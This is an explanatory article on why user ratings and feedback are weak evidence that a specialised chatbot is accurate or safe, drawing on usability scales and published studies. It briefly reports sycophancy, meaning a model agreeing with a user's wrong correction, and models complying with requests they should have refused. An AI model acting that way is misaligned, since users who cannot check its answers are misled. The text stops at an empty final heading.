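# User feedback as evidence that a specialised chatbot is useful and safe

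## What a specialised chatbot on a hosted model is, and what its developer can observe

A specialised chatbot is a chatbot for one field or service, such as tax guidance, a university course or a hospital's appointments. Most organisations that make one use a hosted language model, which runs on its provider's computers, instead of training their own. The organisation's software sends text to the model and receives replies through an application programming interface (API). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer models this way. The organisation mostly adds instructions, documents and a chat window.

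The quickest way to find out whether a chatbot works is to ask its users. Developers who do this usually report that most users found the chatbot useful and that none reported harm. What does such a report show about the chatbot?

A small case from Harvard Law School suggests that students' feedback alone may give little indication of how poorly their professors would rate a chatbot. In autumn 2024 the school's Library Innovation Lab built chatbots with about half a dozen professors, loading each one with course or research materials. *Building chatbots for Harvard Law School professors* reports that, in early feedback, most students found the chatbot helpful and would recommend it. The professors graded their chatbots between D and B+, and none of the chatbots gave completely accurate responses. The lab did not set out to run a rigorous study, and the two verdicts are compatible, since a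 study aid can help while getting some things wrong.

### One question, from the user to the log

In an invented example, a charity runs a chatbot for tenants in one city. Landlords there must give tenants two months' written notice to leave. A tenant who receives court papers must reply within 14 days, or the court may decide without her. A tenant types, "My landlord says I have to be out in two weeks. Do I have to go?"

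Her message goes first to the charity's own software, which can inspect it before any model does. The Government Digital Service (GDS) described a real example in *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (October 2025), which explains how the British government's chatbot for official guidance works. GOV.UK Chat's software scans each question for patterns that look like an email address, phone number or card number. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user.

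The next step is retrieval. Software has already split the charity's leaflets and the city's housing rules into short passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The software converts the tenant's question in the same way and selects the few passages whose numbers are closest. Giving those passages to the model to answer from is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. GOV.UK Chat searches roughly 700,000 passages from about 100,000 pages. Retrieval fails more often than one might hope, and the reason for a failure is hard to see. Harvard's Library Innovation Lab found that a chatbot sometimes missed a relevant passage even when the question repeated the passage's wording.

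The software then assembles a package for the hosted model. The package starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the software sends with every conversation. In its system prompt, the charity might tell the model to answer only from the passages, to link to them, and to send anyone with court papers to a telephone helpline. The passages, the earlier turns of the conversation and the new question follow. The software includes the earlier turns because the model may keep nothing from one request to the next. Anthropic describes its Messages API as stateless by default, so the developer's software resends the whole conversation each time. The model receives only this package, so if the tenant has court papers but does not mention them, they do not affect the answer.

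The developer sends the package through the API and receives a draft reply. Many developers check the draft before showing it. GDS uses a second language model to check each draft for unsuitable tone, poor quality and advice the service should not give, and shows the user only replies that pass. The tenant then reads her answer, with links to the leaflets it is based on.

Finally, the software writes a log. A good one holds the question, the retrieved passages, the reply, the exact model version, anything a filter blocked, and any button the user pressed afterwards. GDS stores questions, answers and the details of each model response for 12 months, and the team members who monitor the service can read them. The log is the most detailed record a developer has, but it ends when the tenant closes the window. It doesn't show whether she read past the first line, believed the reply, rang her landlord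 or started packing, unless she comes back and tells the chatbot.

Some builders see far less than this. The Harvard chatbots were custom GPTs, which are chatbots that anyone with a paid account can set up inside ChatGPT without code. The lab and the professors could read a student's conversation only if the student chose to share it. Developers who use the API can't rely on the provider to keep a history either. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days in logs used to catch misuse. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days by default, with exceptions such as conversations that its classifiers flag as breaking its rules. A charity that wants to know in June what its chatbot told people in February therefore needs to have saved the conversations itself.

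### Who controls what

The developer and the provider each control part of the chatbot. Much of what matters for safety is in the provider's part, and the developer can observe little of it.

| Part of the system | Who decides | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, documents, retrieval | Developer | Everything |
| Chat window, warnings, feedback buttons | Developer | Everything, plus what users type and press |
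| Which model to use | Developer, from the provider's list | The model's name and version |
| Training, and the weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets) | Provider | What the provider publishes |
| Default filters and misuse checks | Provider, with some settings left to the developer | Errors and warnings when a check blocks something |
| New versions and retirement of old ones | Provider | The provider's notices |
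| What the user does next | The user | Nothing, unless the developer asks |

Developers easily overestimate the host's filters. Google's API has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempts to get round the safeguards. According to Google's *Safety settings*, these are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because Google considers the models safe enough without them for most uses. Other protections, such as those against content that endangers children, are always on. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has sorted requests by risk, and it can cut off a single user or, after repeated warnings, a whole organisation. Its blocks on individual users currently target suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

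These measures are sensible, but almost none of them protect the tenant from a wrong answer. A reply that gives her the wrong notice period would pass every filter at its strictest setting, because it is polite, lawful and harmless by all of those categories. Providers more or less acknowledge that catching such errors is the developer's job. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to attack their own application to find its weak points, to have a person review outputs before use wherever possible, especially in high-stakes fields, and to give users an easy way to report problems that a person monitors.

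### Safeguards that stay behind in the consumer app

A chatbot built on the same model as ChatGPT or Claude, which millions of people already use, inherits some of the provider's safety work, but less than its developer may assume. It inherits what the provider trained into the model. But ChatGPT and the Claude app are themselves applications, with their own system prompts, tools and screens, and a developer who calls the model through the API gets the model without them. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that updates to the prompt in its consumer apps "do not apply to the Claude API".

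Before the American midterms of November 2026, for example, Anthropic listed its precautions in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Some were in the model's training. Others were in Claude.ai, the consumer site, which includes instructions on political neutrality in every conversation and shows a banner sending people who ask about registration or polling places to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter resource. Web search, which lets the model find news more recent than its training, helps only where someone has enabled it. OpenAI likewise built official voting information into ChatGPT, according to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Anyone making a voting-information chatbot on either company's API would have to arrange for the equivalent of these product features.

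*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), by Page Gardner, summarises a test of seven AI services published in October by Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit Gardner founded. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were wrong or out of date on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude did worst, with one answer in three wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT. Gardner does not say in the summary whether the test used Claude's consumer app or its API. This matters to a developer because the error rate may differ between the two.

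In March 2024, researchers who had tested five models on election questions through developer interfaces noted in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. So a charity that tries its tenancy questions on Claude.ai and likes the answers has tested Anthropic's application rather than its own.

### Four things to evaluate

"Does the chatbot work?" can be a question about the model alone, the application's answers, a person using the application, or what happens to that person afterwards. A chatbot, including the tenants' chatbot, can do well at any one of these levels and still fail at the next.

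Suppose the charity starts by testing the model. It writes 200 questions on housing law, includes the correct rule with each, and the model gets 190 right. This is a fair test of whether the model can read a rule and apply it. Providers also publish scores at this level, which need careful reading. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that two Claude models responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of 600 election prompts. That test measured whether the models helped with legitimate requests and refused harmful ones, not whether they had the right date for the polls, so its results are compatible with one voting answer in three being wrong that October.

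The 95% model can still give a false answer in the application, even when it works as intended. For example, the charity's documents still include an old leaflet saying that the city requires only two weeks' notice, which was the rule until last year. The application retrieves the leaflet, and the model follows its instructions and answers faithfully from it, wrongly telling the tenant that two weeks is enough and she must go. To catch this error, the charity has to test the whole application, from question to reply, against answers that its housing lawyers have written in advance. GDS keeps a similar set for GOV.UK Chat, pairing users' questions with ideal answers.

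So the charity removes the leaflet and runs such a test, and the lawyers pass every reply. The tenant asks her question again. The reply tells her, correctly, that two weeks' notice is not valid and she need not leave on that date. Its third paragraph adds that anyone who has received court papers must respond within 14 days. She received hers ten days ago, but she reads only the first sentence, feels better and puts the phone down. The lawyers would mark this reply correct, but it fails on task success, which is whether the user reached a correct answer or decision. More test questions from lawyers would not reveal the failure, because lawyers read the whole reply. To measure task success, the charity has to watch real tenants, or people very like them, use the chatbot.

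In the last version, she reads to the end, rings the helpline and files her reply on day twelve. The chatbot has helped her make the right decision, but at the hearing the judge finds that she owes four months' rent and still orders her out. The outcome, meaning what later changed in the user's life or work, is as bad as if she had never asked. If the landlord had lost interest instead, she would have stayed in her flat whatever the chatbot told her. The charity exists to improve outcomes, but it can't judge from one tenant's outcome how much the chatbot contributed. For that, it would need to know how similar tenants fared without the chatbot.

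Finally, suppose there is a thumbs-up button under each reply. The tenant who got the old two-week rule received a clear, courteous answer with a link to a real leaflet, and she had no way of knowing the leaflet was out of date. The tenant who stopped at the first sentence was relieved, and the one who filed on time was well served. Any of them might press the button, and would do so within a minute or so of reading, weeks before the consequences. All three lose their homes, two of them because of what they took from the chatbot. If all three pressed the button, the charity's log shows three satisfied users and no report of harm.

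## Kinds of user feedback and how to collect them

Explicit feedback is a judgement a user gives when asked or invited to, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is what a user's behaviour suggests, such as when she rephrases a question, corrects the chatbot or leaves. The tenants' charity could collect several kinds of each.

| Kind | What prompts it | What it can reveal | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
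| Thumbs rating | A button under a reply | Which replies people liked | One press mixes tone, speed, relief and accuracy |
| Reason chosen from a list | A menu, usually after a thumbs-down | Faults in categories the charity can count | Users can pick only faults the charity thought of, and "wrong" only if they noticed |
| Free comment | An empty box | Problems nobody foresaw | People who write differ from people who don't |
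| Questionnaire | A request after use | Scores to compare between versions | A score for impressions looks like a score for quality |
| Interview | An invitation from a researcher | What the user understood, and why she acted | People misremember, and are polite to whoever is asking |
| Observed session | A researcher sets a task and watches | Where people stop reading, misread or give up | People may take more care with an audience than at home |
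| Correction in conversation | A reply that misses the point | The fault in the user's words, sometimes with the remedy | The user may be wrong, or may have changed her mind |
| Behavioural trace | Nothing; the software records it | What everyone did, including people who never comment | One action can have opposite causes |
| Complaint | Harm or annoyance bad enough to make someone write in | Serious failures, some of which surface weeks later | A user who never connects the harm with the chatbot never complains |

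### Asking people and watching them

Thumbs ratings are better evidence when the developer chooses whom to ask. Asking at random can reach people who would never press a button unprompted, whereas people who volunteer feedback mostly do so because something broke, according to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026). *Evaluating the Usability of an HIV Prevention Artificial Intelligence Chatbot in Malaysia* (Ni, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested a scripted chatbot that helped men who have sex with men to get HIV tests. The chatbot collected ratings at random, in 127 of 393 interactions, with the question "Do you think this chatbot is useful?" It received 200 ratings, because some men rated it more than once, on different topics. Of these, 185 (92.5%) were thumbs-up, but they don't show what the men found useful.

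Comments come only from the people who choose to write them. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) surveyed patients at a German psychotherapy clinic. Of the 245 who had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, 100 answered an open question about it. They were on average five years older than those who left it blank, and fewer of them had used a chatbot only once in the past three months. A developer who reads only comments therefore learns more about regular users than about people who tried the chatbot once.

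Watching people is slow, but it can expose problems that users don't know they have. In the 1980s John Brooke ran a usability programme at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. He recalls in *SUS* (2013) that his team filmed customers one at a time, for up to half an hour each, as they worked through set tasks. The charity could do something similar by giving a volunteer a set of mock court papers, letting her ask the chatbot about them, and then asking what she would do and by when. A few such sessions might well show that nobody reads the third paragraph of a particular reply, which a thumbs button would probably never reveal.

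### The System Usability Scale

Brooke's team also needed a quick way to get a numerical score from people who had just spent half an hour using frustrating software, so he created the System Usability Scale (SUS), now perhaps the best-known usability questionnaire. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements are favourable and score the answer minus 1, while even-numbered statements are unfavourable and score 5 minus the answer. Each statement therefore scores 0 to 4 points, and multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a result from 0 to 100.

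Suppose a tenant answers 4, 2, 4, 1, 4, 2, 5, 2, 4, 2.

| Statement, shortened | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it often | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 4. I would need technical help | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
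| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 8. It is cumbersome | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

The points add up to 32, and 32 × 2.5 = 80. This is a good score, since Ulster University gives 68 as the benchmark. It does not mean that 80% of users were satisfied or that 80% of answers were right. None of the form's statements covers whether the answers were true, so the tenant who got the out-of-date two-week rule could honestly have filled it in the same way.

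That isn't a defect in the SUS, which Brooke built to measure perceived usability. He started with 50 candidate statements and had 20 colleagues use them to rate two programs, one easy to use and one almost impossible. He kept ten whose answers correlated strongly with one another, at 0.7 to 0.9 in absolute value, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The checklist in HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025) records no reliability measure or validity test in his original paper, but Brooke cites later research that supports the scale's reliability and validity.

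In his earlier research on displays for industrial plant operators and decision aids for doctors, where mistakes were dangerous, Brooke mainly measured whether people reached the right conclusion with little effort and few mistakes. He treated their opinions of the system as a minor matter. He gave opinion more weight with office software, where a reputation for being difficult could reduce sales. A chatbot for tenants facing eviction is much closer to a decision aid for doctors than to office email, yet developers of such chatbots often use the questionnaire that was made for office email.

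A chatbot can get a good usability score even when users are lukewarm about its answers, as one small trial shows. In *A Generative Artificial Intelligence empowered chatbot*, Nikou, Guliya and colleagues (2024) gave student teachers a study chatbot built on OpenAI's API, and ten of them rated it after using it to prepare an essay. Its SUS score was a good 76.36. On four further questions about effectiveness, including whether its responses were helpful and relevant, the average was 3.19 out of 5. The researchers call that high, though it is barely above the midpoint. Some participants also worried that students would take wrong answers as fact, which the SUS score could not have shown.

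### Questionnaires made for chatbots

The SUS predates modern chatbots and has no items about conversation. Two newer scales include such items, and both come closer to covering the quality of answers.

Ulster University's *Chatbot Usability Questionnaire* (CUQ) has 16 statements, half of them favourable, and also gives a score out of 100. It covers, for example, whether the chatbot explained its purpose, understood the user and coped with errors. The statement most closely related to accuracy is "Chatbot responses were useful, appropriate and informative." In *Towards validating a chatbot usability scale* (2023), 26 people rated three chatbots that the researchers considered good, average and poor, then rated them again two weeks later. The scores distinguished the three chatbots, and people's second scores correlated with their first at above 0.7. So the CUQ can distinguish a usable chatbot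 from an unusable one, at least when the difference is large enough for researchers to agree on it beforehand.

The other scale, the BUS-11, is based on a larger study. Borsci, Schmettow and colleagues (2022), in *A confirmatory factorial analysis of the Chatbot Usability Scale*, collected 1,292 questionnaires from 209 people about 26 customer-service chatbots. They cut an earlier 15-item version to 11 items, covering how easy the chatbot is to find, how well it converses, the information it gives, privacy and waiting time. Answers to the items are highly consistent with each other, with a reliability of 0.89 out of a maximum of 1.

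The item "I feel like the chatbot's responses were accurate" measures perceived accuracy, which a developer might mistakenly report as accuracy. In one task, participants had to find out from a railway's chatbot how much it costs to store luggage at a New York station, and the instructions let them move on to the questionnaire whether or not they had succeeded. A participant who came away with the wrong price could still agree that the responses felt accurate, and nothing in the validation would have detected the error.

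Borsci and colleagues also point out that a satisfaction scale can be reliable because it consistently picks out either people who are easily pleased or chatbots that please people. Developers want the second kind of reliability, which takes many chatbots as well as many people to test. With only 26 chatbots, the BUS-11's five-part structure fitted less well when the analysis compared chatbots than when it compared people. Borsci and colleagues had not yet tested the scale outside customer service, and they recommend adding other scales for uses such as medical treatment.

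### Do separate ratings measure separate things?

Many developers instead write their own questions, one for each quality they care about. The German clinic did this, asking 185 patients to rate chatbot responses and their experience on scales from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 57 for usefulness, 72 for understandability, 50 for trust in the responses, 54 for how emotionally understood patients felt, and 59 for the experience as a whole. The patients had mostly used ChatGPT, not specialised chatbots, but a developer's own form could easily look the same.

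The ratings correlated with one another at 0.55 to 0.73, so patients who rated one quality highly tended to rate the others highly too. Any two ratings shared roughly 30% to 53% of their variation, as estimated by squaring the correlations. Diel and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which one general impression influences every answer. They add that they wrote the questions themselves and have no evidence that the questions are reliable or valid.

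A halo effect isn't the only possible explanation. People have good reason to trust answers they have found useful, so ratings of usefulness and trust should rise and fall together to some extent even if each measures its own quality perfectly. The patients also rated understandability 22 points higher than trust on average, so they weren't giving everything the same mark. People who used chatbots more often gave higher ratings for usefulness and trust, but not for understandability, which suggests that the questions didn't all measure the same thing.

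Patients who had turned to a chatbot in a personal crisis and found it unhelpful rated its understandability at 54, against 71 among those who had not used one in a crisis. Disappointment may have lowered the first group's score, or people in distress may find the text harder to follow, which a developer would need to know. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

The charity could test this on its own form by showing testers pairs of replies with the same tone and length, one of which gives the wrong notice period, and telling them which is wrong only after they have marked both. If both replies get the same mark for accuracy, the question is measuring something else. Until the charity has run this test, it should treat high marks on five such questions as closer to one favourable opinion than to five separate findings.

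Asking patients about a particular occasion revealed a problem that their general ratings had obscured. The overall ratings leaned positive, with an average of 59, but 82 of the 121 patients who said they had used a chatbot in a personal crisis said it hadn't helped. That result is far more worrying than the average rating, although it doesn't measure how chatbots handle psychiatric emergencies, because the patients decided for themselves what counted as a crisis.

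### The user who leaves after one answer

Behavioural traces require no effort from users and cover all of them, but they can be hard to interpret. Very commonly, a log shows that a tenant asked one question, got one answer and never came back. The same log could come from a tenant who learned what she needed, one who decided that the chatbot was useless, one who left for an unrelated reason, or one who, like the tenant who stopped at the first sentence, went away happy but badly informed.

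In the Malaysian study, 304 of the 334 users came only once, and most interactions lasted between one and five minutes. Those figures alone don't show whether users left because they were dissatisfied or because they had got what they needed. The chatbot also took orders for free HIV self-testing kits, and users placed 260 orders. Leaving after one visit looks like success in those cases. The reason for leaving is less clear in the remaining third or so of interactions, though some of those users may have come to look up a clinic.

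The test kit orders were useful evidence because users ordered a kit only if the visit had been of some use, and the software could record the order. The charity could add something similar, such as a link to the court's reply form or a helpline number that appears nowhere else. It could also contact a random sample of people who left after one answer, if they had agreed to be contacted. A click on the court form would distinguish the tenant from people who gave up, though it wouldn't show that she knew her deadline.

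Other traces are just as ambiguous. Ni and colleagues counted the messages in each interaction and treated a higher count as greater engagement, but a long conversation can also mean that the chatbot kept giving irrelevant answers. Return visits look more clearly favourable. More frequent users in the German survey gave slightly higher overall ratings, although Diel and colleagues note that dissatisfied people may have stopped using the chatbot. If so, the average rating among regular users could rise even if the chatbot had not improved.

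### Is feedback in conversation too noisy to use?

Users can correct a chatbot in conversation without filling in a form, and in the best corrections they state exactly what is wrong. Researchers disagree about how useful these corrections are to developers.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) make the sceptical case in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They read 109 conversations from two public collections and labelled each message after the first. They recognised four types of negative feedback: the user rephrases the request, says that the reply is wrong, says how to correct it, or asks for something missing. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half of users' messages contained such feedback. Praise was rare, and some of it was for complying with requests the model should have refused.

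Finding the feedback automatically was hard. GPT-4o-mini, given the best instructions Liu and colleagues devised, found only 36% of the feedback messages in full conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether feedback leads to better answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for replies that had drawn a negative response, one based only on the user's request and the other also on the failed reply and the user's feedback. A reward model, trained to score answers, rated the version written with feedback higher only 48% of the time when it was given the feedback, and 19% when it was not. They also trained two small models on the new answers. Training on the versions written with feedback helped in most comparisons on a benchmark of short questions, but on a harder benchmark it always gave worse results than training on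 the versions written without it.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the scoring is at fault. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had models revise the original replies, once with the complaint and once without it. They then had another model check whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, rather than judge which revision was better overall. Seeing the complaint raised the share of issues fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

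They also used an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers, to compare the revisions. On the real conversations, it favoured revisions written without feedback. Even where only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge picked it in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. In the remaining cases it preferred the unfixed answer or called a tie. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model which cannot fix an error is also worse at recognising when someone else has fixed it, and that judges tend to favour improvements in style. If they are right, Liu and colleagues' reward model may have missed real corrections for the same reason.

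The figures from real conversations need some caution. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first filtered out complaints that reflected one person's preferences and would not apply to everyone asking the same question, such as asking for a pasta recipe and then wanting it vegan. This left only 47.9% of the feedback. The automated check for whether an issue was fixed also agreed poorly with human annotators on real data, with a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Because that check scored revisions against the complaint, a model that had read the complaint had an advantage, whether or not the user was right.

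Their artificial test is more convincing because they planted the errors in good answers and so knew what a correct repair looked like. Kappa was 0.81. Feedback that explained the fix raised the repair rate from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one. In a smaller run, telling the models only that something was wrong raised the rate by 3 and 10 percentage points respectively. So feedback can carry information that a model lacks, and calling it "too noisy to use" is an overstatement.

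For the charity, though, this makes conversational feedback a good way to find answers that need checking but a poor way to measure accuracy. Both studies asked whether feedback helps to repair an answer, and neither showed that counting complaints reveals how often a chatbot is right. Users can also be wrong. If a chatbot correctly tells a tenant that two weeks' notice is invalid, she may object, "But my landlord says it's the law." Giving way to her would be sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. A housing adviser should check her correction before anyone acts on it.

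### Designing the form

A user can judge different things depending on when the charity asks. Directly after a reply, she can say whether it was clear and whether it dealt with her question. At the end of a session, she can fill in a usability scale such as the System Usability Scale (SUS). *Revitalizing SUS, the System Usability Scale* quotes the original instructions, under which users fill in the scale after using the system but before any discussion, so that they record a first reaction. She can't say whether the advice held up in court until weeks later. The charity should choose at random whom to ask at each point, and record how many people it asked and how many answered.

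Neutral wording makes it as easy to criticise as to praise. "Do you think this chatbot is useful?" encourages people to say yes. A more neutral question is "How useful was this answer, if at all?", with as many unfavourable options as favourable ones and a "not sure". The SUS mixes favourable and unfavourable statements to stop people agreeing with everything, but Brooke reports later research showing that the mixture confused some users and led researchers to make scoring errors. He also cites a finding that people whose first language isn't English had trouble with the word "cumbersome", which can be replaced with "awkward". A charity whose tenants speak many languages should test its questions on a few tenants first.

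The most useful question to ask users may be "What will you do next, and by when?", which doesn't ask for an opinion. If a tenant with court papers types "nothing, I can stay", the charity knows at once that the answer has failed her, even if she rates it highly. An adviser who sees her reply the same day can still ring her.

Users need a separate way to report answers that could hurt someone, without having to choose a star rating first or wonder whether anyone reads the comments. The charity could put a "Report a harmful answer" link on every page, send those reports to a named member of staff, and show a telephone number for anyone who needs help now. Staff must also read ordinary comments promptly, because people will disclose emergencies in any comment box. In the German survey, 17 of the 100 people who commented described using a chatbot in acute distress or while having suicidal thoughts.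 Every patient in that study went on to see a clinician, who assessed the risk, but people who fill in a web form usually won't be seeing a clinician afterwards.

The charity should link each piece of feedback to the log entry for the exact reply it concerns, along with the model version and system prompt in use at the time. Otherwise it can't tell whether a complaint is about the old leaflet or the new one. Diel and colleagues recorded only the chatbot's brand, so their ratings of "ChatGPT" may cover several generations of the model with different safety behaviour.

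That link also creates a privacy problem. Before publishing their data, Diel and colleagues separated the comments from the ratings and shuffled them. They still withheld 12 of the 100 comments because details such as family circumstances, dated events or rare combinations of diagnoses might have identified the writer. A filter that looks for email addresses and phone numbers, like the one in GOV.UK Chat, would miss most of these details. In the study by Ni and colleagues, a record linking a man to his questions about HIV could have put him at risk, because Malaysian law criminalises same-sex acts. The researchers anonymised their data. A tenant may also want to keep her complaint from her landlord.

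The charity can keep the link for its own investigations, limit who may open it, delete it after a fixed period, and remove it from anything it shares. It should also tell users beside the button, before they press it, that sending feedback lets staff read the conversation. It should ask permission to contact the user later with a separate box, unticked by default, and refusing should not affect the help she gets.

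## Usefulness: satisfaction, correct answers and better results

A well-designed form can show the charity what tenants think of its chatbot. It is harder to find out whether the chatbot is useful to them, partly because "useful" can mean at least five things.

Satisfaction is how pleased a user is with the experience, including the chatbot's speed and tone. Perceived usefulness is how useful the user says the chatbot was. Answer correctness is whether the reply is true and includes everything that matters, judged against an answer experts wrote beforehand. Task success, as before, is whether the user then reached a correct answer or decision, judged by a standard experts set beforehand. The outcome is what later changed for the user.

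Satisfaction, correct answers and better results don't always go together, so the charity can't measure only the easiest one and infer the rest. Some invented cases show how, for any two of them, a chatbot can achieve one without the other.

| Pair | How the two can come apart |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction and perceived usefulness | A tenant finds the chatbot slow and irritating, but says it gave her the form she needed |
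| Satisfaction and correctness | A tenant is delighted to read, wrongly, that she can ignore her court papers |
| Satisfaction and task success | A tenant hates reading that she owes the rent, but rightly decides to offer a repayment plan |
| Satisfaction and outcome | A tenant resents the chatbot's six questions, but her answers reveal a fault in the notice that saves her flat |
| Perceived usefulness and correctness | The reply is right, but the tenant already knew all of it |
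| Perceived usefulness and task success | A tenant calls the reply very useful, then writes the wrong deadline in her diary |
| Perceived usefulness and outcome | A tenant values a template letter about her broken boiler, but her landlord ignores it |
| Correctness and task success | The reply gives the wrong deadline, but the tenant rings the helpline to check and responds in time |
| Correctness and outcome | The reply gives the wrong deadline, but the landlord drops the case anyway |
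| Task success and outcome | A tenant does everything right and loses at the hearing |

A thumbs-up/thumbs-down button costs almost nothing, but it measures only satisfaction and perceived usefulness. A housing lawyer has to check whether answers are correct, and measuring task success requires both a lawyer and some tenants. Measuring outcomes requires a comparison group of tenants who did not use the chatbot, and outcomes can take months to appear.

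### The argument that users know best

Developers who rely on the cheap measures have a respectable argument for doing so:

1. A chatbot is useful to someone if it helps her get what she came for.
2. She knows better than anyone what she came for.
3. After using the chatbot, she can tell whether she got it.
4. If the charity asks her, she will answer accurately.
5. So her opinion is the best evidence of whether the chatbot was useful to her.

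The second premise is usually true, but experts tend to forget it. A lawyer reading a transcript may admire a thorough answer about possession orders without realising that the tenant only wanted to know whether she could safely go to work the next day.

The first premise is less secure, because users may not share the organisation's aim when they use the chatbot. A pupil may open a study chatbot to get an answer, while the school wants him to learn how to work it out. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how the charity asks for feedback and how polite its tenants are.

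Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. It holds for clarity, since the tenant is the best judge of whether she understood a sentence. It also holds for convenience and for tasks whose results users can check. For example, the Malaysian men who ordered HIV self-testing kits through a chatbot could see whether their kits arrived.

The premise fails when people use a chatbot because they lack the knowledge to check its answers. A tenant who asks what notice period applies, for example, can't tell whether the answer is right. People who ask a chatbot for legal or medical advice are normally in the same position, so the argument is weakest for many of the chatbots whose accuracy matters most.

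Users' opinions still have some value. People without expert knowledge may have some sense of when an answer is unreliable, and researchers can measure how good that sense is by asking people what they thought of a chatbot and also scoring what they did with it.

### Good answers from the model, poor answers from its users

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, did this for medical advice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

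The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through at most two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions that had led them to it. Each group produced 600 responses.

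Working alone from the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the best course of action in only 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. A developer who had tested only the models would have measured whether their answers were correct but learned almost nothing about whether people could complete the task with them.

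The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users had named one, for example, the control group's success rate would have been about 47%. Chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

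The transcripts show at which stage correct answers dropped out. For each stage, the table gives the share of cases in which at least one relevant condition appeared.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

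The main problem between the first row and the second was that participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read a random sample of 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors ask about these details because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

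Leaving out a small detail could greatly change a chatbot's advice. Two participants described the same bleed on the brain to GPT-4o in very similar terms, including a terrible headache and a stiff neck, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that participant to seek emergency care, and told the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would care about that detail, but Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the reason for such a dramatic change in the response isn't known.

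The difference between the second and third rows reflects participants who had a relevant condition on the screen and didn't use it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

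Cheaper tests without human participants didn't reveal these problems. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave a correct answer. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios from real people.

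After the scenarios, Bean and colleagues asked participants whether they would recommend language models to friends and family. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend them for medical purposes, even though they had been worse at identifying conditions and no better at deciding what to do. The Llama 3 and Command R+ groups' answers did not differ significantly from the control group's. Recommending language models in general isn't quite the same as being satisfied with one conversation, but a developer who had surveyed only the GPT-4o users would have seen encouraging results and no sign that these users had been worse at identifying conditions.

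Confidence was somewhat more informative, because participants were more confident on average when they had judged the urgency correctly. But GPT-4o users were about as confident as the control group, so average confidence would not have shown that they did worse at naming conditions.

The participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, and felt no pain or fear. Real patients know their own symptoms better than someone who has just read a paragraph about them, so they might describe them more fully. They might also panic and describe them less fully, and the experiment can't show which would happen.

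### Would newer models do better?

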